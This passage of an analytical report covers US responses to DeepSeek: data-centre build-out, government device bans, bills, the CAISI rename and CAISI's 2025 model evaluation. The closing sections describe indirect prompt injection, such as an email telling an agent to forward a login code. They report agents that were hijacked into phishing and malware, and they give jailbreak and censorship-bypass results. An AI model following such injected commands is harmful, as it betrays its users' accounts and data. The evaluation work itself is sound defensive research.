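### Power supply

Federal steps on electricity had even less legal force. In autumn 2025 the Energy Department started a programme called "Accelerating Speed to Power/Winning the Artificial Intelligence Race". Mondaq's *US Department of Energy Requests Public Input* describes its first step as another request for information, this time on speeding up power plants and transmission lines, with comments due by 21 November. A Ratepayer Protection Pledge, in place by March 2026, stated that households should not have to pay for new power infrastructure for AI. Biden's order had set the same principle for the whole industry and made it a condition of leasing federal land.

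Much of the power for the first Stargate sites depended on state decisions, which an order about federal permits does little to change. In November 2026 Texas permitted 620 gas engines, with a capacity of 2,582 megawatts, at the Stargate campus in Shackelford County. *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026) also reports that Texas had just ended a two-month pause in such permits and that its governor-elect had promised another pause. In New Mexico the state land office blocked a gas pipeline to another Stargate site.

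### Why build more if models are getting cheaper?

Epoch AI estimates that by November 2026 the Abilene data centre had computing power equal to 1.02 million H100s, enough in principle to repeat V3's two months of training in under three hours. If DeepSeek had shown that a good model needs so little computing power, it was unclear what the rest of Abilene's capacity was for.

A cheap training run can still lead to a large bill for chips, because serving users accounts for much of the computing. Running a model takes about a third as much computing per token as training it, so processing 44 trillion tokens for users takes V3 as much computing as training on 14.8 trillion did. If, for illustration, 100 million people each used 5,000 tokens a day, they would reach that total in about three months. A model that reasons at length before answering, as R1 does, might use ten times as many tokens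 and reach it in nine days.

The other reason for adding capacity was further training. Amodei had argued that companies put their savings into larger models. When OpenAI leased capacity at Portsmouth in August 2026, it cited both reasons: its "projected long-term needs for frontier training and growing demand for our products". OpenAI (2026) does not mention China.

Sceptics doubted that enough paying customers would appear. Joe Tsai, chairman of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, told a conference in Hong Kong in March 2025 that he saw the beginnings of a bubble, because developers were building data centres before they had customers. Alibaba had pledged more than $50 billion for AI and cloud computing a month earlier. DeepSeek's methods cut the cost of running a model as well as training it, so serving the same number of users takes fewer chips. A company that spends billions on the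 best model may also struggle to earn the money back if a rival gives away something nearly as good a few months later.

Demand for data centres has held up so far. The industry's computing capacity kept growing about 2.5-fold a year after R1, and when OpenAI dropped a planned 900-megawatt expansion at Abilene in March 2026, Microsoft took it over. This is stronger evidence against Tsai's worry about empty buildings than against the worry about profits.

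### Company budgets in early 2025

Budgets are a better guide than speeches to whether DeepSeek changed anyone's plans. Had executives believed that cheap models made data centres unnecessary, they would have cut spending, and had they seen a new Chinese threat that only more chips could meet, they would have raised it. The four largest spenders gave investors these figures:

| Company | Plan in January or February 2025 | Plan in late April or early May 2025 |
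|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $100 billion | no change announced |
| Microsoft (AI data centres, year to June 2025) | about $80 billion | no change announced |
| Alphabet, Google's parent company | about $75 billion | about $75 billion |
| Meta | $60–65 billion | $64–72 billion |

Microsoft published its annual spending figure on 3 January and Meta on 24 January, both before the selloff. Alphabet and Amazon followed on 4 and 6 February, but companies of that size take longer than a week to draw up a year's budget. By the spring only Meta had changed its plan, and it attributed the increase partly to higher hardware prices. The combined total, using the midpoints of Meta's ranges, rose from about $318 billion to $323 billion, or less than 2%. DeepSeek may have affected later budgets, but in its first three months it did not cause these companies to sharply raise or cut their planned spending.

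### What Stargate had built by late 2026

In July 2025 OpenAI restated the Stargate pledge as $500 billion for 10 gigawatts and expected to exceed it, according to RCR Wireless' *Oracle, OpenAI add 4.5 GW of Stargate AI capacity*. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found work under way at seven American sites in April 2026, with more than 9 gigawatts planned between them, but only Abilene was running. Epoch AI put Abilene's capacity at 0.6 gigawatts. Its *Changelog* records that it halved the figure five days later because Oracle had posted that only 200 megawatts of computing equipment was in operation. Later entries in Epoch AI's directory show no computing power online at Milam County in July and the New Mexico site still under construction in September.

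| Site | Planned capacity, gigawatts | Latest known state in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | six of eight buildings delivered by September, all eight probably running by November |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | construction well under way in October |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | under construction in September |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | under construction in July |
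| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | foundations in April |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | foundations in April |
| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 | some land cleared by April |

Abilene's 1.2 gigawatts includes cooling and lighting, while its computing equipment alone draws about 824 megawatts. After 21 of the 48 months, Stargate had therefore delivered either 12% or 8% of the promised 10 gigawatts, depending on which measure OpenAI meant. Epoch AI estimates Abilene's capital cost at $31.2 billion, about 6% of the $500 billion and less than a third of the sum OpenAI had said it would begin deploying immediately. Total spending is higher because builders have also spent money at the other six sites. Epoch AI expects five of those sites to finish at the end of 2028, which leaves almost no room for delay within the four years.

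Crusoe finished the first two buildings at Abilene in a record 12 months, with thousands of people working around the clock. But the next two ran months late, and the site went offline for days at a time in its first winter, according to Cleanview. Crusoe's chief executive put the cost, including on-site gas plants, at $19.2 billion a gigawatt before chips, against the usual $9–11 billion for a data centre without its own power plant. Amazon started a campus in Indiana for Anthropic at about the same time. It drew its power from the grid and passed one gigawatt in March 2026, when Stargate had about a fifth as much.

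The money does not come from a single $500 billion fund. Oracle owns the chips at Abilene and is due to own them at four other sites, while SoftBank is to own those at Milam County and Lordstown. The 20-year Portsmouth lease, which OpenAI announced without using the name Stargate, covers about 8 gigawatts of computing equipment, nearly as much as the original pledge. Construction there will run until 2032. OpenAI pays only as each part is finished, using revenue and money it has yet to raise. The project still depends on permits and financing.

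Nvidia has taken on much of the risk. It agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments to SB Energy, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026). The guarantee covers the first 4.25 gigawatts. Nvidia would cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI left and no other tenant came, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). Nvidia is also the site's only chip supplier, so it is insuring demand for its own products. SB Energy and its lenders would have had little need for the guarantee if they had been certain of finding another tenant.

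## Device bans, investigations and bills against DeepSeek

Officials named DeepSeek in the device bans, so its role in them is much clearer than its role in the data centre plans. Between January 2025 and October 2026, the bans spread from a few agencies and states to the Pentagon, its contractors and most of the civilian government. They apply to public employees and contractors, but private citizens can still use DeepSeek.

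### The app and the weights

DeepSeek's chatbot app and website run on the company's own servers, so whatever a user types goes to DeepSeek, which stores it in China. Chinese law can compel companies there to share data with the authorities. The open weights of V3 and R1 can run on any suitable machine, and an agency that runs R1 on its own server sends no data to DeepSeek. The model still behaves as it was trained to, which includes refusing questions about Chinese politics.

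A ban on the app therefore addresses the data risk but does not restrict use of the weights. Staff may use the weights unknowingly, because other companies can build them into their own products.

### The first bans

The Navy acted first, telling staff by email on 24 January 2025 not to use DeepSeek's models "in any capacity", at work or privately, because of security and ethical concerns about their origin. R1's release four days earlier presumably prompted the ban, which came three days before Nvidia's shares fell and so cannot have been a response to the selloff.

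Others followed within a week. On 30 January the House of Representatives' chief administrative officer told offices not to install DeepSeek on official devices. The next day NASA blocked it, and Texas became the first state to ban it from government devices. New York and Virginia did the same in February, and The Conference Board's *State and Federal Governments Move to Ban DeepSeek on Government Devices* also lists Tennessee. By mid-March bureaus of the Commerce Department had told staff not to "download, view, access any applications, desktop apps or websites related to DeepSeek", according to Reuters' *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on govt devices* (2025).

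These bans didn't require a new law, since agency heads and governors can decide what runs on equipment they control. But some staff had used the app before it was banned. In February, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the Pentagon's chief information officer whether every department device was now free of the app and whether Chinese servers had been able to extract sensitive information while personnel were using it (Budd, 2025).

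| Who | When | Form | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy | 24 January 2025 | staff email | any use of DeepSeek's models |
| House of Representatives | 30 January 2025 | administrative notice | the app on House devices |
| NASA | 31 January 2025 | staff memo | DeepSeek's products on NASA devices and networks |
| Texas | 31 January 2025 | governor's ban | the app on state devices |
| New York, Virginia | February 2025 | governors' bans | the app on state devices and networks |
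| Commerce Department bureaus | by mid-March 2025 | staff emails | apps and websites on department devices |
| Pentagon and its contractors | by mid-January 2026 | act of Congress | any AI that DeepSeek or High-Flyer developed |
| Most civilian agencies | public in October 2026 | Homeland Security order | DeepSeek's models and technology built with them |

Most of the early bans concerned the app. The Commerce Department email, for example, left it unclear whether R1's weights counted as "related to DeepSeek" if they were downloaded from an American website.

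### The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act

On 7 February 2025, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, introduced the *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (H.R. 1121; U.S. Congress, 2025) with 16 colleagues from both parties. The bill would give the White House budget director 60 days to write standards requiring all executive agencies to remove any "covered application" from their systems. The standards would allow exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security researchers, but agencies that used an exception would have to document how they limited the risk. Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, and two Republicans introduced the same bill in the Senate as S. 765 on 27 February.

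The definition of a covered application has two gaps. It covers the DeepSeek app and any successor "application or service" from High-Flyer or an entity that High-Flyer owns, which arguably leaves out an American company's product that runs on R1's weights. The definition also treats High-Flyer as DeepSeek's owner. CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities* reports that the formal owner is a partnership called Ningbo Cheng'en, which Liang controls through a majority stake. DeepSeek could therefore argue that a new app under another name fell outside the bill.

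SecurityWeek's *House Lawmakers Push to Ban AI App DeepSeek From US Government Devices* reports that the sponsors cited surveillance and misinformation as reasons for the proposed ban, which follows the existing one on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. LaHood added that America could not afford to lose the technology race with the Chinese Communist Party. Removing an app from federal phones protects federal data but does not affect the quality of American or Chinese models.

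Attorneys general from 21 states urged Congress to legislate, but neither the House nor the Senate version of the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act left committee. PolicySoup's page on the Senate bill lists no hearing, committee meeting, report or amendment. The TikTok ban became law in December 2022 as part of a large spending bill, and the DeepSeek ban eventually took a similar route.

### The Select Committee's report of April 2025

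The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party made the fullest official case against DeepSeek in its report *DeepSeek Unmasked*, published on 16 April 2025. The committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, released the report together. The committee's press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), overstates the report in several places, and much of the press coverage repeated its overstated claims.

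The committee's strongest evidence concerns DeepSeek's handling of user data. DeepSeek's own privacy policy confirmed that it collected chat histories, device details and typing patterns and kept them in China. Security researchers had found that the app sent some data without encryption, which would let outsiders read it in transit. Others had found code on the web login page that linked it to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company that the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. The committee concedes in its report that "the extent of data transmission remains unconfirmed", yet its press release says DeepSeek "covertly" passes Americans' data to the Communist Party. DeepSeek had publicly disclosed that it stored the data in China, and the committee showed no case in which the Party had obtained an American user's data. The committee did establish a serious exposure, which is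 reason enough to keep the app off government phones.

Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, objected that American AI companies also collect users' data without explaining what they do with it. Huot-Marchand (2025), in *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*, quotes her as saying that the country should "start with our own environment here". Her objection is a good argument for a privacy law covering every company, but a weaker one against device bans, because American companies don't answer to Chinese intelligence law.

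The best-known statistic in the report is that DeepSeek altered or suppressed its answers on politically sensitive topics in 85% of cases. It comes from a test that the software company Promptfoo published the day after the selloff. Webster explains the method in *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek*. Promptfoo wrote questions on subjects that Chinese censors were likely to forbid, about 20 for each subject, and used AI to generate more until it had 1,360. Webster noticed that R1's stock refusals skipped its usual written reasoning, so he counted every answer without reasoning as censored. That gave 1,156 answers, or exactly 85%. He wrote that most of the uncensored questions were not specific enough to China.

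Promptfoo measured how often R1 refused questions chosen because it would probably refuse them. Some asked for more than information, such as ways to get around local media restrictions and broadcast pro-independence messages in Taipei. Webster had not yet run the questions on American models, which might have refused some of them for other reasons. R1's refusals were also inconsistent. Ars Technica got detailed answers to some questions that Promptfoo had recorded as refused, according to Kowatek's repost, *The questions the Chinese government doesn’t want DeepSeek AI to answer*.

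The press release omits the qualification about sensitive topics and gives the share as "more than 85% of DeepSeek's responses". If one question in a hundred from ordinary users touched such a topic, the true share would be below 1%. The censorship is real, and Webster found it in the open model too, which matters for the choice between banning the app and banning the weights. He also found it crude, because changing a question's setting from China to another country, or asking for the answer as fiction, often got past it.

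The committee relied on Patel and colleagues for its chip count, and gives their estimate as at least 60,000 Nvidia chips (10,000 each of the A100, H800 and H100, and 30,000 H20s). These are the 50,000 Hopper chips from their January analysis plus High-Flyer's old A100s, so the report adds no independent count. It states that the United States "currently" restricted tens of thousands of these chips. By then it restricted all of them, because the government had imposed a licence requirement on the H20 that same week. But before the rules tightened, Nvidia could lawfully have sold all of them to China except the H100s, a sixth of the total.

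The committee also cited a criminal case in Singapore, which it said concerned illegal exports of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. Prosecutors there had charged three men with fraud, and the connection to Nvidia chips came from the press. Smuggling to DeepSeek remained plausible, but the report did not prove it.

Nvidia replied that it follows the government's directions on what it may sell "to the letter", according to Huot-Marchand. This answers the complaint that it designed chips to fit under the limits, which was legal, but not the question of whether resellers passed H100s to DeepSeek. The committee sent Nvidia a separate letter demanding details of its sales in China and Southeast Asia.

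The evidence of links to the state is the weakest. The committee traced DeepSeek's ownership to Liang and found at least $420 million of initial funding from High-Flyer. As evidence of a state role, it cited DeepSeek's location in a subsidised technology corridor in Hangzhou, its ties with state-linked hardware distributors and a state-backed laboratory, and the military research of an academic who had taught Liang. Many Chinese technology companies have similar connections, and these do not show that officials direct DeepSeek. The report describes "Xi Jinping Thought" as guiding local policy in the corridor, which is a government project. The press release instead links it to DeepSeek's owner, whose name it misspells.

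The report also judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had distilled American models in violation of their owners' terms. The press release stated this as fact, while the version from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), kept the word "likely". DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment. A month earlier, CSIS had warned against attributing DeepSeek's results to theft and propaganda, since some of the company's technical advances were its own.

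The committee's recommendations included a ban on federal purchases of Chinese AI models and on their use on government devices. This was much broader than H.R. 1121, which covered only DeepSeek's app.

### Wider bills and the defence act

Josh Hawley had already proposed a far broader bill on 29 January 2025, which would have barred imports of AI technology from China and exports to it. Since a model's weights are technology, an American who downloaded R1 could have broken the law. American companies would also have lost lawful access to models that Trump and Cornyn hoped they would build on. Congress did not take up the bill.

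Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi introduced the No Adversarial AI Act in June 2025, based on their own recommendation. It would require the government to keep a public list of AI systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and bar agencies from using them without an exemption. A later House bill, the *Securing Federal Devices from Chinese Applications Act* (U.S. Congress), would keep all Chinese apps off federal devices except for research or intelligence work that the law requires. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists neither bill as enacted. Its list of enacted laws is selective and, in August 2026, contained only a law against non-consensual sexual images.

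The ban that did pass is section 1532 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025. The enacted text, which the legal database AGORA reproduces in *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, gave the Pentagon 30 days to order the removal of AI, but only AI that DeepSeek, High-Flyer or High-Flyer's affiliates developed. For AI from other companies in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or on certain US blacklists, the defence secretary must merely "consider" issuing guidance. A model from Alibaba thus stays legal at the Pentagon under this section unless the secretary decides otherwise. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) and the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* both describe the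 section more broadly, as a prohibition on AI from all four countries.

The section has a narrow target, but it is drafted much more tightly than H.R. 1121. It covers "any artificial intelligence" that DeepSeek developed, so it applies to model weights on a Pentagon server as well as to the app. It closes the ownership gap by naming DeepSeek separately from High-Flyer and by covering any developer that High-Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least 20%. It is less clear whether the section covers an American company's modified copy of R1, which would have to count as DeepSeek's own work or a "successor" to it.

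Contractors may not use the banned AI to perform a Pentagon contract, but the section does not restrict their other business. The secretary can waive the ban case by case for research, testing, counterterrorism and other military operations, or "mission critical functions". Section 6604 imposes a parallel ban on the intelligence agencies. Congress is unlikely to have named DeepSeek without R1, but the law firm Freshfields places both bans in a line of defence acts that began removing foreign suppliers years earlier, most notably Huawei in the act for 2019. The Huawei clause was harsher because it also barred agencies from hiring companies that used Huawei equipment anywhere in their business.

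### Reviews and blacklists

The executive branch published little about its own investigations. The National Security Council released no findings from the review that Leavitt had announced on 28 January 2025, and the Commerce Department did not report the outcome of its inquiry into whether DeepSeek had obtained restricted chips through Singapore. The department did publish CAISI's tests of DeepSeek's models in September 2025.

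In the most serious accusation, an unnamed State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to get advanced American chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. If the government could prove this, it would have a strong case for blacklisting DeepSeek.

Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* reported in June 2026, citing two people familiar with the matter, that an interagency committee had approved DeepSeek for the Commerce Department's Entity List the year before. The committee includes the Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments and adds companies by majority vote, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. A listing takes effect only once Commerce publishes it, and Commerce had not published DeepSeek's.

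American companies need a licence to ship goods, software or technology to a listed company, and BIS would probably refuse to grant one. A listing would not stop Americans from using DeepSeek. Exporting the best chips to China already required a licence, so a listing would have mattered most for the ordinary hardware and software that DeepSeek could still buy without one.

Reuters attributed the delay to diplomacy, reporting that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. Listings for more than 100 other companies flagged as security risks were also pending, and BIS had added no one to the list since October, the longest gap in over a decade. BIS did not comment on DeepSeek and said that it used many enforcement tools every day. China's Foreign Ministry repeated its opposition to the list, while Global Times'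 *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) carried the view that a pause would help stabilise relations. Reuters' account rests on anonymous sources, but the lack of additions to the public list supports it. For this period at least, the administration treated DeepSeek as less important than the trade relationship.

Nine Republicans in Congress, including several committee chairs, also asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to add DeepSeek to the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, according to Han's *US lawmakers urge Pentagon to add DeepSeek, Xiaomi*. The update of 8 June 2026 added 65 entities, by the count in WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). DeepSeek was apparently not one of them, judging by The Wire China's account.

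### The Homeland Security order of 2026

On 19 October 2026, while the Entity List was frozen, the Department of Homeland Security made public the broadest ban on DeepSeek, an order to remove it from federal civilian agencies' systems. The order dates from late July, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. Chen (2026), in *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies*, notes that the announcement came a couple of days after DeepSeek released a new model. That release could not have prompted the order, which was issued in July.

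The department explained its decision briefly. Woollacott's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that it cited data protection and the risk of malware, while Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026) reports that it did not specify the threats. Both can be right if officials named kinds of risk without describing an incident. Data protection had been a known concern since the first week, so it does not explain why the order took 18 months.

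China reacted angrily, but the order harms DeepSeek less than an Entity List entry would, because it takes away some users without restricting the company's suppliers. That may be why the administration was willing to issue the order but not to add DeepSeek to the Entity List.

Agencies have to remove DeepSeek's models and any technology that others developed with them, including outside services. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, expects those services to be hard to track. An agency can block an app by its name or web address, but to find R1 inside a supplier's product, it has to know which model the supplier started from, and the supplier may have bought that part from someone else. Distillation makes the search harder, because a supplier using one of the Llama models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs could describe its product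 as running on an American model.

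## Safety policy in 2025: the Paris summit and the renamed AI Safety Institute

The Trump administration dropped Biden's safety policies for American companies in the same months as the device bans, but DeepSeek had far less to do with this than with the bans. Trump signed the first two orders before the DeepSeek shock, when Nvidia's shares fell on 27 January 2025. The later steps, at a summit in Paris in February and at the Commerce Department in June, came after the shock, but neither Vice President JD Vance nor Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick named the company in their accompanying statements.

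### The two January orders

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January through Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (Federal Register, 2025). It was 59th on a list of 78 items, between an order on Covid vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. To justify the whole list, Trump cited diversity programmes, open borders, "climate extremism" and the burden of regulation. He gave no reason specific to AI and did not mention China.

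Revoking Biden's executive order did not by itself undo what agencies had done under it, so three days later Trump issued Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He told David Sacks and two other advisers to review every step agencies had taken under Biden's order and identify any that might obstruct the new policy, which was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those steps where the law allowed. The White House budget director got 60 days to rewrite two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and the advisers got 180 days to write what became the AI Action Plan.

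"Dominance" implies rivals, but Trump named none. He signed the order four days before the selloff and three days after R1's release, which was very little time for a new Chinese model to shape a presidential order on a subject he had campaigned on. AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14179* says this second order revoked Biden's order. Trump's March letter to the speaker of the House, printed as *House Document 119-28* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), confirms that Order 14148 had already done so.

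Together the two orders ended the reporting requirement for very large training runs without replacing it with another safety requirement. They left the AI Safety Institute in place, but its future now depended on the review.

### The Paris summit

France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February, two weeks after the selloff. Britain had started the series in 2023 to focus mainly on safety. By Paris the focus had moved to innovation and competition, according to DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025). The French government announced more than €109 billion of AI investment at the summit, as CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* reports. Washington was therefore not alone in turning toward faster AI development, and France had its own economic reasons.

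The choice of delegates was an early sign of the American position. The White House sent members of its science and technology office but no technical staff from the AI Safety Institute, according to the Reuters article *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025). DeepSeek was also a topic in Paris. A preview in the Cyprus Mail (2025) named both DeepSeek and Trump in its headline and said it was unclear whether the Americans would agree with other countries on anything.

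On 11 February, Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He made four points: American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", excessive regulation could kill the industry, AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and it should create jobs for American workers (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He added that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*), but conceded that not all safety concerns "go out the window" (Hodges, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, 2025).

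The only regulations Vance attacked by name were the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, and its privacy law, the GDPR. He was less direct about China, and Mobile World Live noted that he never said the country's name. He accused "hostile foreign adversaries" of using AI to rewrite history, surveil users and censor speech, according to Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, and promised to block such efforts. He also warned other countries against cheap, subsidised technology from authoritarian states. Listeners could easily have applied that warning to DeepSeek, although a hedge fund had paid for its models. It would also have suited Huawei's network equipment years earlier. On domestic policy, Vance tied the coming action plan to "the president's recent executive order", which Trump had signed before the selloff.

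At the end of the summit, 61 countries and regional blocs signed a non-binding declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. It called for AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy" and sustainable "for people and the planet", among other things, as DW (2025) reports. China signed, but the United States and Britain did not.

The Americans gave no immediate reason, according to Deccan Herald. A likely one is the declaration's title, which contained both "inclusive" and "sustainable". Three weeks earlier, Trump had attacked diversity and climate policies in Order 14148. The British government cited national security and "global governance", according to BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, and a spokesperson complained that the text lacked practical clarity. Because Britain had founded the summits to discuss safety and also refused to sign, the American refusal is poor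 evidence by itself of a retreat from safety. Vance's speech and the absence of the institute's staff are better evidence. It is unknown exactly when the White House decided not to sign. The decision may well have come after the selloff, but it fits positions Trump had taken before it.

### What CAISI kept, lost and gained

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes the old institute's job as understanding and defining AI's risks and offering guidance on reducing them. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) contains the new mandate.

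| | AI Safety Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Parent body | NIST | NIST |
| Agreements with developers | voluntary | voluntary |
| Tests of American models | for dangerous abilities | for "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons |
| Guidance | on reducing AI risks in general | on the security of AI systems, plus voluntary industry standards |
| Foreign models | not a stated task | their abilities, adoption and vulnerabilities, including backdoors |
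| Work abroad | cooperation with other countries' safety institutes | opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology |
| Power to block a model's release | none | none |

Lutnick said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", although the old institute had no power to limit them. The renamed institute continued its main work of testing models for dangerous abilities.

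The institute's scope narrowed. Lutnick's examples of risk were all security threats, and the word "demonstrable" could exclude dangers that researchers can describe but not yet show in a test, such as a future system escaping human control. The institute's international role changed most. It had worked with foreign governments on safety, but now had orders to protect American companies from those governments' rules, much as Vance had done in Paris.

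Observers disagreed about how much this mattered. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Chris MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), at Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. The mandate supports both readings, because it continued the testing of American models but changed the priorities around it.

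DeepSeek probably influenced one part of the change, the institute's new tasks. The review that Trump ordered in January had already put the institute's name and purpose in question, and the attack on regulation repeated what he had said before R1. But the new tasks included measuring "the adoption of foreign AI systems" and assessing "adversary" models for backdoors and malign influence. Washington had come to see such adoption as a practical concern only in January, because of DeepSeek's app and weights. Lutnick named neither DeepSeek nor China, so the link is inferred from how closely the tasks fit the company. In July, the AI Action Plan explicitly told CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China, and CAISI tested DeepSeek first.

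### The September 2025 evaluation

CAISI published its results on 30 September. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI tested R1, its update R1-0528 and the newer V3.1. It compared them with three OpenAI models (GPT-5, the smaller GPT-5 mini and the open-weight gpt-oss) and Anthropic's Opus 4. The 19 benchmarks included public tests and private ones that CAISI built with universities and other agencies. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives many of the detailed scores.

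| Test | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercises solved (Cybench) | 40% (V3.1) | 74% (GPT-5) |
| Software problems fixed (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 63–67% |
| Average cost of similar results | $1.00 (V3.1) | $0.65 (GPT-5 mini) |
| Agents that tried to send out two-factor login codes when attacked | 37% (R1) | 4% |
| Malicious requests answered after a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |
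| Misleading Chinese state narratives, in English | 5% (V3.1) | 2–3% |
| Misleading Chinese state narratives, in Chinese | 12% (V3.1) | 2–3% |

The cost row sets DeepSeek's cost at a dollar for illustration.

#### Performance and cost

The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. According to NIST's summary, it solved "over 20% more tasks" in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the gap was largest. On SWE-bench Verified, the American model solved 67% of the problems and V3.1 solved 55%, a relative difference of about 22% but only 12 percentage points. Lutnick's claim that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind" fits the results of the hacking exercises better than those of the software problems. Tom's Hardware (2025) pointed out that CAISI had not tested V3.2, which DeepSeek released the same week. V3.2 was too new for any evaluator to have included, but its absence meant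 that the results did not cover DeepSeek's latest model as of 30 September.

The finding on cost surprised people who knew DeepSeek for low prices. A task's cost is the price per token times the number of tokens used, so a model at half the price costs more if it needs over twice as many tokens. Ticong reports that CAISI counted retries and tool use, and that these erased much of DeepSeek's price advantage. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the fullest attack on the evaluation, Eric Hartford dismissed the result as a claim about cost per token with no published method. But CAISI had compared the cost of reaching similar results, which is more useful to a customer.

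The heading's claim that DeepSeek's models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models" rests on a comparison with one American model, GPT-5 mini, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). GPT-5 mini is a small model that OpenAI sells cheaply. The result does not show that GPT-5 or Opus 4 cost less than V3.1. A company that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own machines pays for hardware and electricity instead of tokens.

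#### Agent hijacking

An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as access to email or a bank account, to carry out tasks. Hijacking works because an agent receives its user's instructions and outside material in the same stream of text. An attacker hides a command in an email or a web page, and the agent may follow it. NIST also calls this indirect prompt injection.

The institute had developed its method before it was renamed, in tests on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It used AgentDojo, a free testing framework from researchers at ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. According to NIST, each test scenario combines a legitimate task with a malicious one. For example, a user might ask the agent to summarise recent emails, one of which contains a command to forward a login code to a stranger. If the agent forwards the code,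 the evaluators count it as hijacked. The hijacking rate is the share of scenarios in which the agent is hijacked.

Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious commands as agents running on the leading American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that hijacked agents running on V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of attempts.

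A ratio of 12 can make the American models look safer than they are, because attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, five attempts at 37% would succeed at least once 90% of the time, and five at 4% would do so 18% of the time. The difference is large, but a company that gave an American agent access to its bank account would still need other protection.

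Hartford's main objection was that CAISI did not clearly distinguish DeepSeek's app from downloaded weights, which send no data to China. By his reading, the full report also contains no evidence of backdoors or spyware, but hijacking requires neither. An agent with access to email can send a password to a criminal whether it runs in Ohio or Hangzhou, because the model chooses the action and the agent's software carries it out. CAISI's use of downloaded weights makes its hijacking result more relevant to American businesses, but it also means that the evaluation did not test DeepSeek's hosted service, the main target of the early device bans.

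#### Harmful requests

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's training to refuse harmful requests. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Ticong gives ranges of 95–100% for DeepSeek and 5–12% for the American models on requests such as help with phishing and malware.

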